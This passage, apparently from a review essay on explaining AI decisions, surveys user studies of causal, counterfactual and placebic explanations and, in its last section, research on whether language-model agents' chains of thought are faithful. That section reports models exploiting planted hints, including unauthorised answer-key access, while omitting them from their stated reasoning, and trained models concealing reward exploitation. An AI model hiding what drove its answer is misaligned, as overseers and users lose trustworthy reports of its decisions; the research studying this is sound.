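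This is the opposite of what the weakest version of the claim implies, which is that the substitute is attractive precisely when people are in a hurry. The wording of the explanations probably accounts for the result. In Trapp and colleagues' template, a counterfactual names the device, the state the user expected, the things that should have happened and the things that should not have. A causal explanation of a single rule can leave most of this out. The study measured only what people preferred, so it doesn't show which explanation they learned more from.

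### Predicting an agent's next move

Game-playing programs usually learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward, whereas a lamp follows a rule that somebody wrote. Each of the agent's actions may also make sense only as preparation for a later one. Experiments with these programs are therefore closer to the commentators' problem, though participants could normally take their time.

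In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on a simplified version of StarCraft II with four possible actions. They drew a graph of which quantities in the game affect which others, and the software learned the strength of each link from the agent's play. To explain an action, the software followed the links from that action to the rewards. For example, when a participant asked why the agent had not built a barracks, the answer was that it chose a supply depot instead to have more depots, so that it could destroy more enemy units and buildings.

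The researchers divided 120 people equally among four conditions. Participants watched five short clips, each with a written description of the scene. One group got no explanations. A second got "relevant variable" explanations, of the form "this action is likely to increase that quantity". The third got simple causal explanations, and the fourth got more detailed ones. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, earning two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer.

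| Explanation | Average score, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Causal, simpler | 10.90 |

The simpler causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation (*p* = 0.006) or relevant-variable explanations (*p* = 0.034). The detailed version did not differ significantly from any other condition. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the first two groups had learned very little they could use.

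The second group read a description of the scene alongside a conditional forecast of the form "This action is likely to increase that quantity". They therefore had something like the commentators' combination of "what" and "what could happen", but they predicted hardly better than people with no explanation (*p* = 0.93). This counts against the stronger version of the claim, that the combination is as useful as a why-explanation. The comparison is confounded, though, because the causal explanations also named the agent's goal, and a forecast that mentioned the goal might have done as well.

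Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not reflect the improvement in their prediction scores. Participants rated the simpler causal explanations as significantly more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly in self-rated understanding or in trust in the agent.

These why-explanations, like Artosis's reasons for AlphaStar's extra workers, may not give the real causes of the network's choices, because the graph describes how actions affect the game and the researchers supplied its structure by hand. Madumal and colleagues checked this indirectly by using the learned graph to predict the agent's actions. The predictions were right about 95% of the time in StarCraft but only 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot, so an explanation based on the robot's graph could have been persuasive but wrong.

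Forecasts did better when added to a why-explanation. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same group first asked 30 people to write their own explanations of a StarCraft agent's behaviour. Most of the 240 explanations mentioned a future action that depended on the current one, so the commentators were not unusual in looking ahead. The researchers then added such an action to their causal explanations, explaining, for example, that the agent trained soldiers "to enable" an attack. Ninety people tried three scenarios, with a different kind of explanation for each.

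When the explanations also included the agent's predicted future action, people answered 60%, 80% and 81% of the questions correctly in the three scenarios, compared with 38%, 62% and 46% with no explanation. These explanations were significantly better than plain causal ones only in the third scenario (81% against 50%), where people had to work with the agent and choose their own next action. The comparison can't show how much the prediction itself helped, because the new explanations also came from a more accurate model of the agent and could include a threshold, such as the best number of soldiers to have. Still, it makes sense that a prediction would help in the third scenario, since people working with the agent need to know what it is preparing to do.

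A newer tool also helped people predict an agent's behaviour, although the evidence is slight. *CausalXRL* (2026) shows users a graph of causal links in a strategy game. In a small study with experts, the group given the graph for the current situation got all eight prediction questions right, while the comparison group got four of eight right. Even if all sixteen answers were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time.

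### Reasons taken from the agent itself

Some agents can supply reasons that do not depend on an outsider's graph. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built one for a small strategy game in which it had to choose which of four objects to attack. The agent estimated the future score that each choice would bring, broken down by type of reward:

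$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q_c(s,a),\qquad a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}Q(s,a)$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is a possible action and *c* is a type of reward, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or a penalty for damaging a friendly one. $Q_c(s,a)$ is the score of that type that the agent expects if it takes the action. $Q(s,a)$ is the total, and the agent takes the action $a^{*}$ with the highest total. A bar chart of the $Q_c(s,a)$ scores therefore shows the numbers the agent used to choose. It doesn't show why the agent expected those numbers, so the researchers also made "saliency maps", which highlight the features of the situation that most affected each estimate.

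The researchers tested the bars and maps with 124 people, none of whom had studied AI. The control group saw each action, its consequences and the score, which amounts to a complete what-explanation. The other groups also saw the bars, the maps or both. After fourteen decisions, participants described in writing how the agent worked, and the researchers marked their answers against a list of concepts. Only the group that saw both the bars and the maps did significantly better than the control group (*p* = 0.005).

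The most telling result concerns a fault in the agent. During training it sometimes acted at random, and so sometimes fired on its own side. It learned to expect penalties for this, and still expected them after the random actions stopped. Eight participants noticed that the agent was "paranoid" in this way, and all eight had seen the bars. Watching it play or reading a description of its moves would not have revealed the fault, because the agent never seemed to attack a friend when it had another option. This is a practical example of a defect that an auditor needs a why-explanation to find.

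More explanation did not always lead to better predictions. Before each decision, participants guessed which object the agent would attack, and no group improved during the session. At three of the fourteen decisions, the group with both bars and maps predicted worst and the control group predicted best. One control participant got a decision right by assuming that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some people with full explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. The group with full explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, although they had at least eight minutes per decision. At four other decisions, at least three-quarters of the control group predicted correctly, so a what-explanation was enough. It was not enough when the agent did something counter-intuitive, but every group did worse than random guessing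 at those decisions.

### Showing what the agent did not do

Unlike these experiments with game-playing agents, an experiment with simulated cars gave people counterfactuals as the main alternative to reasons. Its counterfactuals described what would have followed from a different decision. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that stops for pedestrians: "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians." This suggests the car's purpose to a listener who assumes the car was built to avoid hitting people. The bank's statement is a different kind of counterfactual, because it describes how the decision would have changed with the circumstances, as in "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped."

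In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tested counterfactuals that change the decision. Three agents drove a simulated car on a motorway and earned rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, with the rewards weighted differently for each agent. At a chosen moment, the software forced the agent to take its second-best action, then let it drive normally for seven steps. Viewers saw this path and the path the agent actually took in the same video.

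The researchers compared this video with a bar chart of expected rewards like the one Anderson and colleagues used. They describe the video as an answer to "what if?" and the chart as an answer to "why?". Participants had to work out which of two rewards an agent prioritized. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation, and a fourth group saw only clips of the agent driving. In the second, 49 people saw all three types.

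| What participants saw | Share correct, first study | Share correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent driving | 0.31 | not tested |
| Actual and counterfactual paths | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Both paths and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The paths and the bars did not differ significantly in either study (*p* = 0.22 and *p* = 0.064), but this is only weak support for the substitute, because studies with about 30 people in each group could have missed a real difference. The bars scored higher both times, and in the second study the difference was close to significant. Neither explanation worked well alone. Average scores were between 0.40 and 0.48, yet the sample question offers two answers, so guessing should get half of such questions right. These averages are hard to reconcile with the article's statement that both explanations beat random guessing.

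Adding reward bars, the why-explanation, to a description with counterfactual outcomes produced a large gain of about 0.22 in each study (*p* < 0.001 for both). The gain would have been small if the description could substitute for a why-explanation. The two explanations therefore gave people different information, or at least information that they could not extract from either one alone. Part of the gain may have another cause, because the combined version appears to have included reward bars for the counterfactual action as well as the real one. Practice may also have contributed in the second study, where participants always saw the combination last, but the first study does not have this problem.

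Participants did not prefer the explanations that helped them most. In the second study, the combination helped most, but 53% ranked it last, while 57% ranked the video of the two paths first. Satisfaction and confidence did not differ significantly between any of the groups. In the first study, the people who saw only clips of driving gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, but had the lowest share of correct answers.

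Experiments with other counterfactuals have had mixed results, and most did not compare counterfactuals with reasons. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) told 37 people how the situation would have had to differ for an agent to act as expected. These people identified the causes of the agent's failures better than 33 people who got no explanation. *RACCER* (2023) tested two ways of generating counterfactual situations on 153 people, and those who saw the new method's output predicted the agent's actions with 76% accuracy. Both experiments suggest that counterfactuals can be useful, but neither shows whether a plain reason would have been more useful.

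*ACTER* (2024) tested a method that finds an earlier sequence of actions that would have prevented an agent's failure. In a study of sixty people, one group saw the full counterfactual, while the other learned only which past action to change, not what to change it to. The full version did not help people diagnose or correct failures. *ACTER* notes that participants had to reason about long chains of events. The same is true in a StarCraft match, where a counterfactual about one move may depend on everything that happens in the next five minutes.

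### The missing comparison

A direct test of the commentators' substitute would give one group a description with statements about what could happen or would have happened, give another group a why-explanation of the same behaviour, and compare what they learned. No such test of the combination Dodge and colleagues described has turned up, although one may exist among the articles that cite them. Amitai and colleagues came closest for counterfactual outcomes, and found no significant difference between these and reasons. Madumal and colleagues came closest for forecasts, and found that reasons worked better. Neither group set out to test the combination.

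Other studies have included parts of this comparison. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles* collected descriptions, counterfactuals and two kinds of causal explanation from 54 people who had watched the same driving scenes. It then had 382 other people rate the explanations, but left out the descriptions because it focused on causal content. A new study could use the existing material to compare the descriptions and counterfactuals together with the causal explanations. Psychologists have also compared single "if only" and "because" sentences about automated decisions, but without a running description like a commentator's.

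Researchers seldom test counterfactuals on people, which makes the gap less surprising. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) cites a finding that only 7% of articles proposing a new counterfactual method include any evaluation with users. There are also few counterfactual methods for agents that act over time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts six works that compare an agent's real sequence of actions with a counterfactual one, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes counterfactual methods for these agents as limited to simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

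A good test would need at least four groups: description alone, description with forecasts, description with counterfactuals about the decision, and a why-explanation. The texts should be equally long, which they were not in *Wait But Why*. Half of each group should watch live and half should be able to pause, to show how much time pressure matters. Participants should answer questions about what happened and what caused it, and make predictions in new situations. Some of the situations should contain two sufficient causes, or a backup cause that never took effect. True counterfactuals are most misleading in such cases, and a random selection of clips might include none.

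## Experiments comparing "if only" and "because" sentences

The experiments with games, cars and decision trees compared explanations that differed in length, content and wording at once. Psychologists in Dublin have tried to isolate the effect of wording by stating the same fact about a decision in two different sentences. For example, a bank could tell a customer, "If you had asked for a smaller loan, we would have approved it," or "We refused the loan because you asked for a large amount." *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) uses a similar pair to introduce four experiments on whether the wording affects what people learn.

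Ruth Byrne, who worked on several of these studies, has a theory of why it might. She holds that people understand a sentence by imagining the possibilities it describes. Someone who hears "Mary was over the limit because she drank five units" at first imagines only what happened. Someone who hears "Mary would have been under the limit if she had drunk three units" imagines both that alternative and what happened, that she drank more and was over the limit. People can also think of alternatives after a "because" sentence, but this takes a further step.

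Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite an eye-tracking study in support of the theory. People who heard a counterfactual looked at several pictures on a screen, while those who heard a causal statement looked at only one. Keeping two possibilities in mind takes effort, which may be why people who reflected on an imagined misfortune came up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. The theory therefore suggests that people learn more from counterfactuals but that counterfactuals take more effort to understand, which may be another reason Trapp and colleagues' participants preferred causal explanations when time was short.

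### A description, a reason and a counterfactual

Warren and colleagues tested the theory with SafeLimit, an imaginary phone app that decides whether someone has drunk too much to drive legally. The app has five inputs: units of alcohol, time spent drinking, weight, gender, and whether the person's stomach is full or empty. The 127 participants guessed the app's decision about each of 40 people from their details. After every guess they saw the correct answer and a sentence, which differed between the three groups. They then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanation, and filled in questionnaires about satisfaction and trust.

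| Sentence, in plain words | Correct answers, both parts | Satisfaction, out of 40 | Trust, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description: John is over the limit | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |
| Causal: he is over because he drank 4 units | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Counterfactual: on 3 units instead of 4, he would have been under | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |

The counterfactual group gave significantly more correct answers than the description group (*p* = 0.003). The causal group scored between them and did not differ significantly from either. The differences were small. In every 40 cases, the counterfactual group got about two more right than the description group and one more than the causal group.

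All three groups saw the app's decision, so the counterfactual group received a description plus a counterfactual. The experiment is fair evidence that adding a counterfactual to a description helps people predict a system. It is much weaker evidence about whether giving reasons helps, because the causal sentence contained less information than the counterfactual. If John would have been under the limit on 3 units, his personal limit must lie between 3 and 4. The causal sentence mentions only the 4 units, which participants could already see in the table of John's details, so it adds only that this was the input to look at. Warren and colleagues suggest that this is why people rated the causal sentences so poorly.

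The type of input made a clearer difference than the type of sentence. Participants improved from the first part to the second on cases about gender and stomach fullness, which each have two possible values. They did not improve on units, weight or time, which can take many values, whichever sentences they had read. Most of what a lender considers, such as income and debt, can also take many values.

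The researchers also chose cases that suited counterfactuals. They took a random case and changed one input in steps until the decision flipped. If it never flipped, they discarded the case and tried another, so every sentence was about an input that could change the decision by itself. This excluded cases like the loan applicant whose low income and high debt were each enough for a refusal. The experiment therefore can't show how people cope when a true counterfactual makes a cause look irrelevant.

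Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), adds two experiments, with 136 and 211 people. It concludes from all three experiments that counterfactuals are slightly better than causal explanations and that people prefer counterfactuals.

### The same fact in both wordings

Celar and Byrne matched the sentences more closely by leaving out the numbers. One group read that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units, and the other read that she was under the limit because she drank few. They also created an unfamiliar version of the app, ChemSafe, which decides whether a chemical is safe to handle, by renaming the inputs of the alcohol cases. Units of alcohol became pH, and body weight became an "occupational exposure limit". The values and logic stayed the same, and only the participants' background knowledge differed.

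In Experiment 1, 177 people each read 16 explained decisions and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. They rated counterfactuals as significantly more helpful than "because" sentences (*p* < 0.001), but the two wordings led to equally accurate predictions (*p* = 0.71) and equal confidence. Familiarity with the topic affected accuracy more than wording did, as participants predicted 66% of the alcohol decisions correctly and 56% of the chemical ones.

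People in the chemical version got about nine of the 16 cases right, and guessing would have got about eight. Since both explanations left people this close to guessing, they may be equally good or equally useless, and we can't tell which without a description-only group. The task was also hard, because Celar and Byrne chose cases in which the blood alcohol level was close to the legal limit.

### Deciding for oneself

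Celar and Byrne suspected that the second possibility in a counterfactual is more useful to people making their own decisions, since people often use "if only" thoughts to plan what to do next time. In Experiment 2, 173 new participants read the same explained cases. For the 16 later cases, they imagined that the details were their own and said whether they would be prepared to drive or handle the chemical. An answer counted as accurate if it matched what the app would have decided.

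This time the counterfactual group was more accurate, but the effect was small, with wording accounting for about 3% of the variation in scores. The counterfactual group scored about 15 percentage points higher than the "because" group when the app's answer was "safe", but about 8 points lower when it was "unsafe".

Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation works best when it mentions the bad outcome. A causal explanation does this when the real outcome was bad ("He was over the limit because he drank on an empty stomach"), and a counterfactual does it when the real outcome was good ("an empty stomach would have put him over the limit"). If they are right, this counts against answering refusals with counterfactuals, because a refusal is a bad outcome and the counterfactual that a bank offers mentions only the good one.

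A simpler explanation of the figures may be that "because" sentences left people more cautious, which would raise their scores in unsafe cases and lower them in safe ones. The counterfactual group was willing to drive or handle the chemical more often in both safe and unsafe cases, by about 12 percentage points averaged over all the cases. The later cases came without explanations, so participants had no sentence about a bad outcome to help them with the unsafe ones.

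The two differences partly cancel, leaving the counterfactual group ahead by about half a case in 16. This is weak evidence for preferring counterfactuals, particularly because the errors are not equally serious. Wrongly deciding to drive does more harm than taking an unnecessary taxi. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

Other evidence favours counterfactuals about better outcomes. *For Better or Worse* (Kuhl and colleagues, 2023) compared four conditions: counterfactuals showing how a result could have been better, counterfactuals showing how it could have been worse, a mixture of both, and no explanation. In an AIhub interview, *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI* (2023), Ulrike Kuhl said that people performed better with the first kind, perhaps because it matched what they were trying to achieve. A rejected applicant who wants a loan next time is in a similar position.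 But the study did not test "because" sentences, so it doesn't settle which wording suits a refusal.

### When the app is wrong

An explanation should also help people notice a bad decision. In Experiments 3a (184 people) and 3b (186 people), Celar and Byrne reversed all the app's decisions and rewrote the explanations to match. For example, a participant might read that someone was over the limit because they had drunk few units. Participants predicted the app's decisions in 3a and made their own decisions in 3b.

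| How often answers agreed with the app | Alcohol | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct app, predicting its decisions | 66% | 56% |
| Reversed app, predicting its decisions | 42% | 52% |
| Correct app, own decisions | 63% | 57% |
| Reversed app, own decisions | 43% | 53% |

Celar and Byrne did not ask participants whether the app was wrong, but the ratings suggest that people noticed its errors when they knew the subject. Participants found the reversed explanations far less helpful in the alcohol version than in the chemical version. Someone who doesn't know what a "PNEC rating" is can't check a claim that a chemical is safe because of it. Using "if" or "because" made no significant difference to ratings or accuracy in either experiment, so neither wording made the faults easier to notice than the other did.

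A loan applicant's situation probably falls somewhere between the two versions. Most applicants would be suspicious if a bank told them that a lower income would have got them the loan, but few could spot a similar mistake about the effect of how many credit accounts they had opened in the past year.

The table also gives a rough measure of how little people learned from the explained cases. Participants who had just seen the reversed alcohol app get 16 cases wrong agreed with it 42% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, they agreed with the correct app the other 58% of the time. People who had seen 16 correct decisions agreed with the correct app 66% of the time. Reversing the examples and explanations thus moved predictions by only about eight points, so most of what people got right came from what they already believed about alcohol.

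### A reason that is not a rule

In these experiments, "causal explanation" has a narrower meaning than "why-explanation". Celar and Byrne follow psychologists in counting any sentence of the form "A because B" as a causal explanation, and they note that AI researchers often reserve the term for cases where a causal model is available. Warren and colleagues also point out that their causal sentences describe single cases and are not general rules.

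Such a sentence leaves out much of how the SafeLimit app decides. Suppose a participant reads that John is over the limit because he drank 4 units. The next person also drank 4 units, but the app decides that she is under the limit because she is heavier and drank them over a longer evening. Nothing in the sentence about John indicates that weight or time matters. The app uses the Widmark equation, a standard estimate of blood alcohol, which in its usual form divides the alcohol by body weight and a factor for sex, then subtracts an amount for each hour that has passed. No group received even a rough statement of this causal rule, from which participants could have learned that weight and time can make up for an extra drink.

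The tie between the two wordings therefore shows that putting a single fact after "if" rather than "because" makes little difference to how well people predict decisions. It does not show that people can do without the rule. The 2009 decision-tree experiment is better evidence on whether they need it, because its why-explanations included the thresholds and the people who read them learned the most.

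In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca and colleagues argue that one-sided, or "unilateral," explanations, which only justify the AI's own choice, often fail to address what the particular user doesn't know. They propose contrasting the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. An ordinary counterfactual explanation also offers a contrast, but the software picks the alternative that needs the smallest change, and that alternative may have nothing to do with the user's mistake.

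### Statements about the past and the future

The commentators' "what could happen" category mixed forecasts with counterfactuals, which leaves open whether people learn the same from both. *Counterfactual Explanations for Prediction and Diagnosis in XAI* (Dai et al., 2022) compared counterfactuals with prefactuals, which describe how an outcome could be different in the future. It reports two experiments with 243 people in total. One used an imaginary app about grass growth on dairy farms, and the other set the same problem on an alien planet.

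Participants either predicted an outcome from its causes or diagnosed a cause from the outcome. For example, a farmer might predict a crop's growth from the amount of fertiliser used, or look at poor growth and work out how much fertiliser was used. People diagnosed more accurately than they predicted. Counterfactuals and prefactuals helped them equally with both tasks, and *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025) reports that people were equally satisfied with them.

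This gives some support for treating the two as interchangeable, at least for a system that stays the same. That support doesn't extend to a commentator's plain forecasts, such as "he is about to attack", which don't link an action to a result.

Nearly all the other experiments measured prediction rather than diagnosis. An applicant who asks why the bank refused the loan is diagnosing, or working back from an outcome to its cause. Prediction scores may therefore underestimate how well people can do this with either type of sentence.

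### Feeling that one understands

People judge their own understanding badly even when no AI is involved. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and helicopters. Most rated themselves highly. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain step by step how the devices worked, and fell again after they tried to answer a question such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

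Explanations of AI can produce the same illusion. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who read explanations of individual decisions overrated their understanding of the system, then lowered their ratings after a test. More recently, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues compared several forms of counterfactual explanation in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*. People's ratings of their own understanding differed between the forms, but their test performance did not.

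The preference for counterfactuals over "because" sentences may be partly an illusion of this kind. Warren and colleagues' counterfactual group rated their satisfaction five points higher than the causal group, although the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. People who had read only "John is over the limit" were at least as satisfied as people who had been told a reason.

Dai's thesis suggests one source of the preference. In six of its experiments, people chose between competing causal explanations, such as two diseases that could account for a patient's symptoms. They tended to prefer a treatable disease to one with no known treatment, although treatability has no bearing on which disease the patient has. Counterfactuals usually mention something that could have been changed, so the same bias may lead people to favor them. These results support Baron's earlier warning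 that people may find an explanation compelling because it offers a plan of action.

Counterfactuals can also persuade people. In five further experiments, Dai presented risky choices in which most people lean towards one option, and had an AI system recommend the other. Participants seldom switched when given only the recommendation, but did so when it came with a counterfactual explanation. A developer could use such explanations to overcome unreasonable distrust of good advice, or to persuade people to follow bad advice.

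### Explanations with no content

An explanation can satisfy people without giving them any information. In a 1970s experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues approached 120 people who were about to use a library copying machine and asked to go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a plain request, 94% agreed when the researcher added "because I'm in a rush", and 93% agreed when the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which added nothing to the request. The empty reason worked for small favours, and Langer and colleagues proposed that people examine a reason properly only when something prompts them to.

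In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea on an app that recommends meals. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. One group saw no explanations. Another saw real ones, for example that the app used age, weight and height to work out calorie needs. The third saw "placebic" explanations, for example that the app needed these details because the algorithm required them. People with placebic explanations reported about as much trust in the app as people with real ones, and more than people with none.

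The explanations also seem to have changed what people did. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, compared with four people in each of the other groups. With groups this small, chance would produce a gap of four to zero about 9% of the time. The placebic text also assured people that they would get the best result from the recommended meal, and some may have responded to that promise rather than to the word "since" that followed it.

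Shymanski and colleagues ran a larger test, with 189 people, and measured learning as well as satisfaction. Participants chose the best age at which to start claiming a US state pension, given a person's lifespan, marital status and benefit level. After each of ten practice problems, they saw the correct answer. One group also received explanations based on the calculation behind it, another received explanations that contained nothing new, and a third received none. All three groups then solved ten more problems without help.

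People rated the informative and the empty explanations as equally satisfying. In the test, however, those who had read informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had read empty ones (*p* = 0.0025), and the empty explanations were no better than no explanation. A satisfaction survey, which many evaluations rely on, would have missed this difference. An experiment that compares an explanation only with no explanation can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of receiving any explanation. Eiband and colleagues therefore recommend an empty explanation as the baseline. None of the Dublin experiments used one, although Warren and colleagues' descriptions were close to one.

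The form of an explanation, like its content, may matter little to trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method software uses to choose which settings to try next. Trust rose above its baseline whether people received explanations as rules, visuals or ordinary language.

Bad explanations don't always persuade people. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people a system that classified images. People underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge, with the help of an AI's prediction, whether songs had done well or badly in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when its prediction came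 with a plausible but bogus explanation than when it came with none.

These results fit with what happened when Celar and Byrne reversed their apps. Anyone can look at a picture or listen to a song and see that an explanation is poor, just as people who knew about drinking rated the reversed alcohol app lower. Few of the people planning a diet or a pension could check the information the software gave them. If this explains the difference, empty explanations will work best on people who know least about how the decision is made, which includes most loan applicants. But a refused loan matters more to an applicant than a short wait at a copying machine, so applicants may read the reason carefully.

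## Action logs, stated reasons and replays of language-model agents

The researchers who tested empty explanations wrote them on purpose. A language model, a program trained to produce text, can explain its own decisions, and these explanations may be wrong without anyone intending it. Many companies now use language models as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs, searching files and sending messages.

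Suppose a bank uses such an agent to decide on loan applications. The what-explanation is the action log, which lists the files the agent opened and the commands it ran. To get a counterfactual, the bank can change one fact in an application, run the agent again and see whether the decision changes. The agent can also give a why-explanation, either when asked or in its "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The bank can't assume that this reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually determined the output.

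Rerunning an agent gives less consistent results than rerunning a credit-scoring formula, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The same application might be approved on one run and refused on the next. A counterfactual about an agent therefore has to compare rates. The bank would have to run the agent perhaps 25 times with an income of £30,000 and 25 times with £45,000, then compare how often it refused the application.

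### Hints that models use without mentioning them

The best-known test of faithfulness involves planting a hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran a large version of it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to one of the answers. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. Another was a message that appeared to give the model unauthorised access to the answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned relying on the hint:

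$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that mention the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Averaged over six kinds of hint, the score was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. For the hint about unauthorised access, the scores were 41% and 19% respectively. So in most cases, a reader of the chain of thought would have found an argument for the answer but not the hint that had changed it. The unfaithful chains were longer on average than the faithful ones, so lack of space was not the reason for the omission.

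Chen and colleagues also trained models in six settings that rewarded choosing a hinted wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

These tests use a counterfactual to check a why-explanation. Sara and Mr Jones needed a reason because their counterfactuals left out so much, whereas here the counterfactual identifies a cause missing from the stated reason. A bank could check its agent the same way. If the agent writes that it refused an applicant because the repayments were too high, but usually approves the same application under a different surname, its stated reason is at best incomplete.

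Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines answers to ordinary questions for contradictions. If a model argues that A is larger than B, and in a separate conversation that B is larger than A, at least one of the arguments is a rationalisation. The rate of such behaviour was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

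The same Claude model therefore looks very unfaithful on one test and almost perfectly faithful on the other. The hint test counts only cases in which something irrelevant has already swayed the answer, and measures how often the model discloses it. The other test measures how often a particular kind of rationalisation appears across ordinary questions. A bank would want to know both results, since an agent that is rarely swayed by an improper factor may still conceal that factor's influence when it occurs.

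Researchers can also intervene on the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026), a paper on faithfulness in reasoning models, describes experiments that cut the chain short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If removing the second half of the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the model did not need that half to reach it. The paper also cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but it used only hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

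Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test mistakes incompleteness for unfaithfulness, because a model that compresses a vast calculation into a few sentences must leave things out. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that the hint test flagged as unfaithful were faithful by other tests. Models also mentioned hints far more often when the researchers gave them a larger reasoning budget, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

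This is close to Lewis's point that every explanation reports only part of a causal history. It is a good reason not to call a model deceptive whenever it omits a hint. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer, because the omitted hint is what changed the answer. An applicant whose surname changed the decision can object to its omission whether the agent's account was unfaithful or merely short.

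Asking the model directly is an unreliable remedy. Models often confirm that they noticed a hint when asked, but when pressed to report hints, they also report some that were never there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that stated reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They would keep it as a way to communicate with users, provided developers check it against causal tests.

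### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

A user could instead ask the model for a counterfactual about its own decision. A counterfactual is easier to check than a stated reason because the user can run the model on the changed input. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) gives the example of a model that assesses a patient's risk and then generates the counterfactual that it would have predicted low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110.

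The experiments used cases that could be written both in ordinary language and as rows in a table, so the models could read and answer in words while the researchers measured the size of each proposed change in numbers. A counterfactual was valid if the model gave the other answer to the changed case, and minimal if no smaller change would have changed the answer. When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the best models almost always gave a valid one, but it was far from minimal. When they asked for the smallest change that would work, the models typically proposed changes too small to alter the answer.

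The two aims conflict. Suppose, for example, that a model predicts high risk when blood pressure is 135 or higher, and a patient's is 150.

| The model's counterfactual | Result of the rerun | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "At 100, I would have predicted low risk" | Low risk: valid | The limit is somewhere between 100 and 150 |
| "At 148, I would have predicted low risk" | High risk: invalid | Nothing, unless they rerun it and find that it is false |
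| "At 134, I would have predicted low risk" | Low risk: valid and minimal | The limit is just above 134, if they know that no smaller change works |

A model that can't report where its limit lies can still give a valid counterfactual by proposing a drastic change, as in the first row. If it proposes a small change, it risks being wrong, as in the second. Only a model with accurate information about its own limit can reliably propose a small change that is valid, as in the third. The high rate of valid counterfactuals is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge, since anyone who knows a little medicine could guess that a patient with much lower blood pressure would count as healthier.

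A counterfactual that overstates the change needed, like the income of 100,000 in Beckers's example, may discourage an applicant, but one that understates it is worse for recourse. If the bank's agent wrongly tells an applicant earning £30,000 that £31,000 would have been enough, the applicant may find slightly better-paid work and be refused again. They can't detect the error beforehand without access to the agent.

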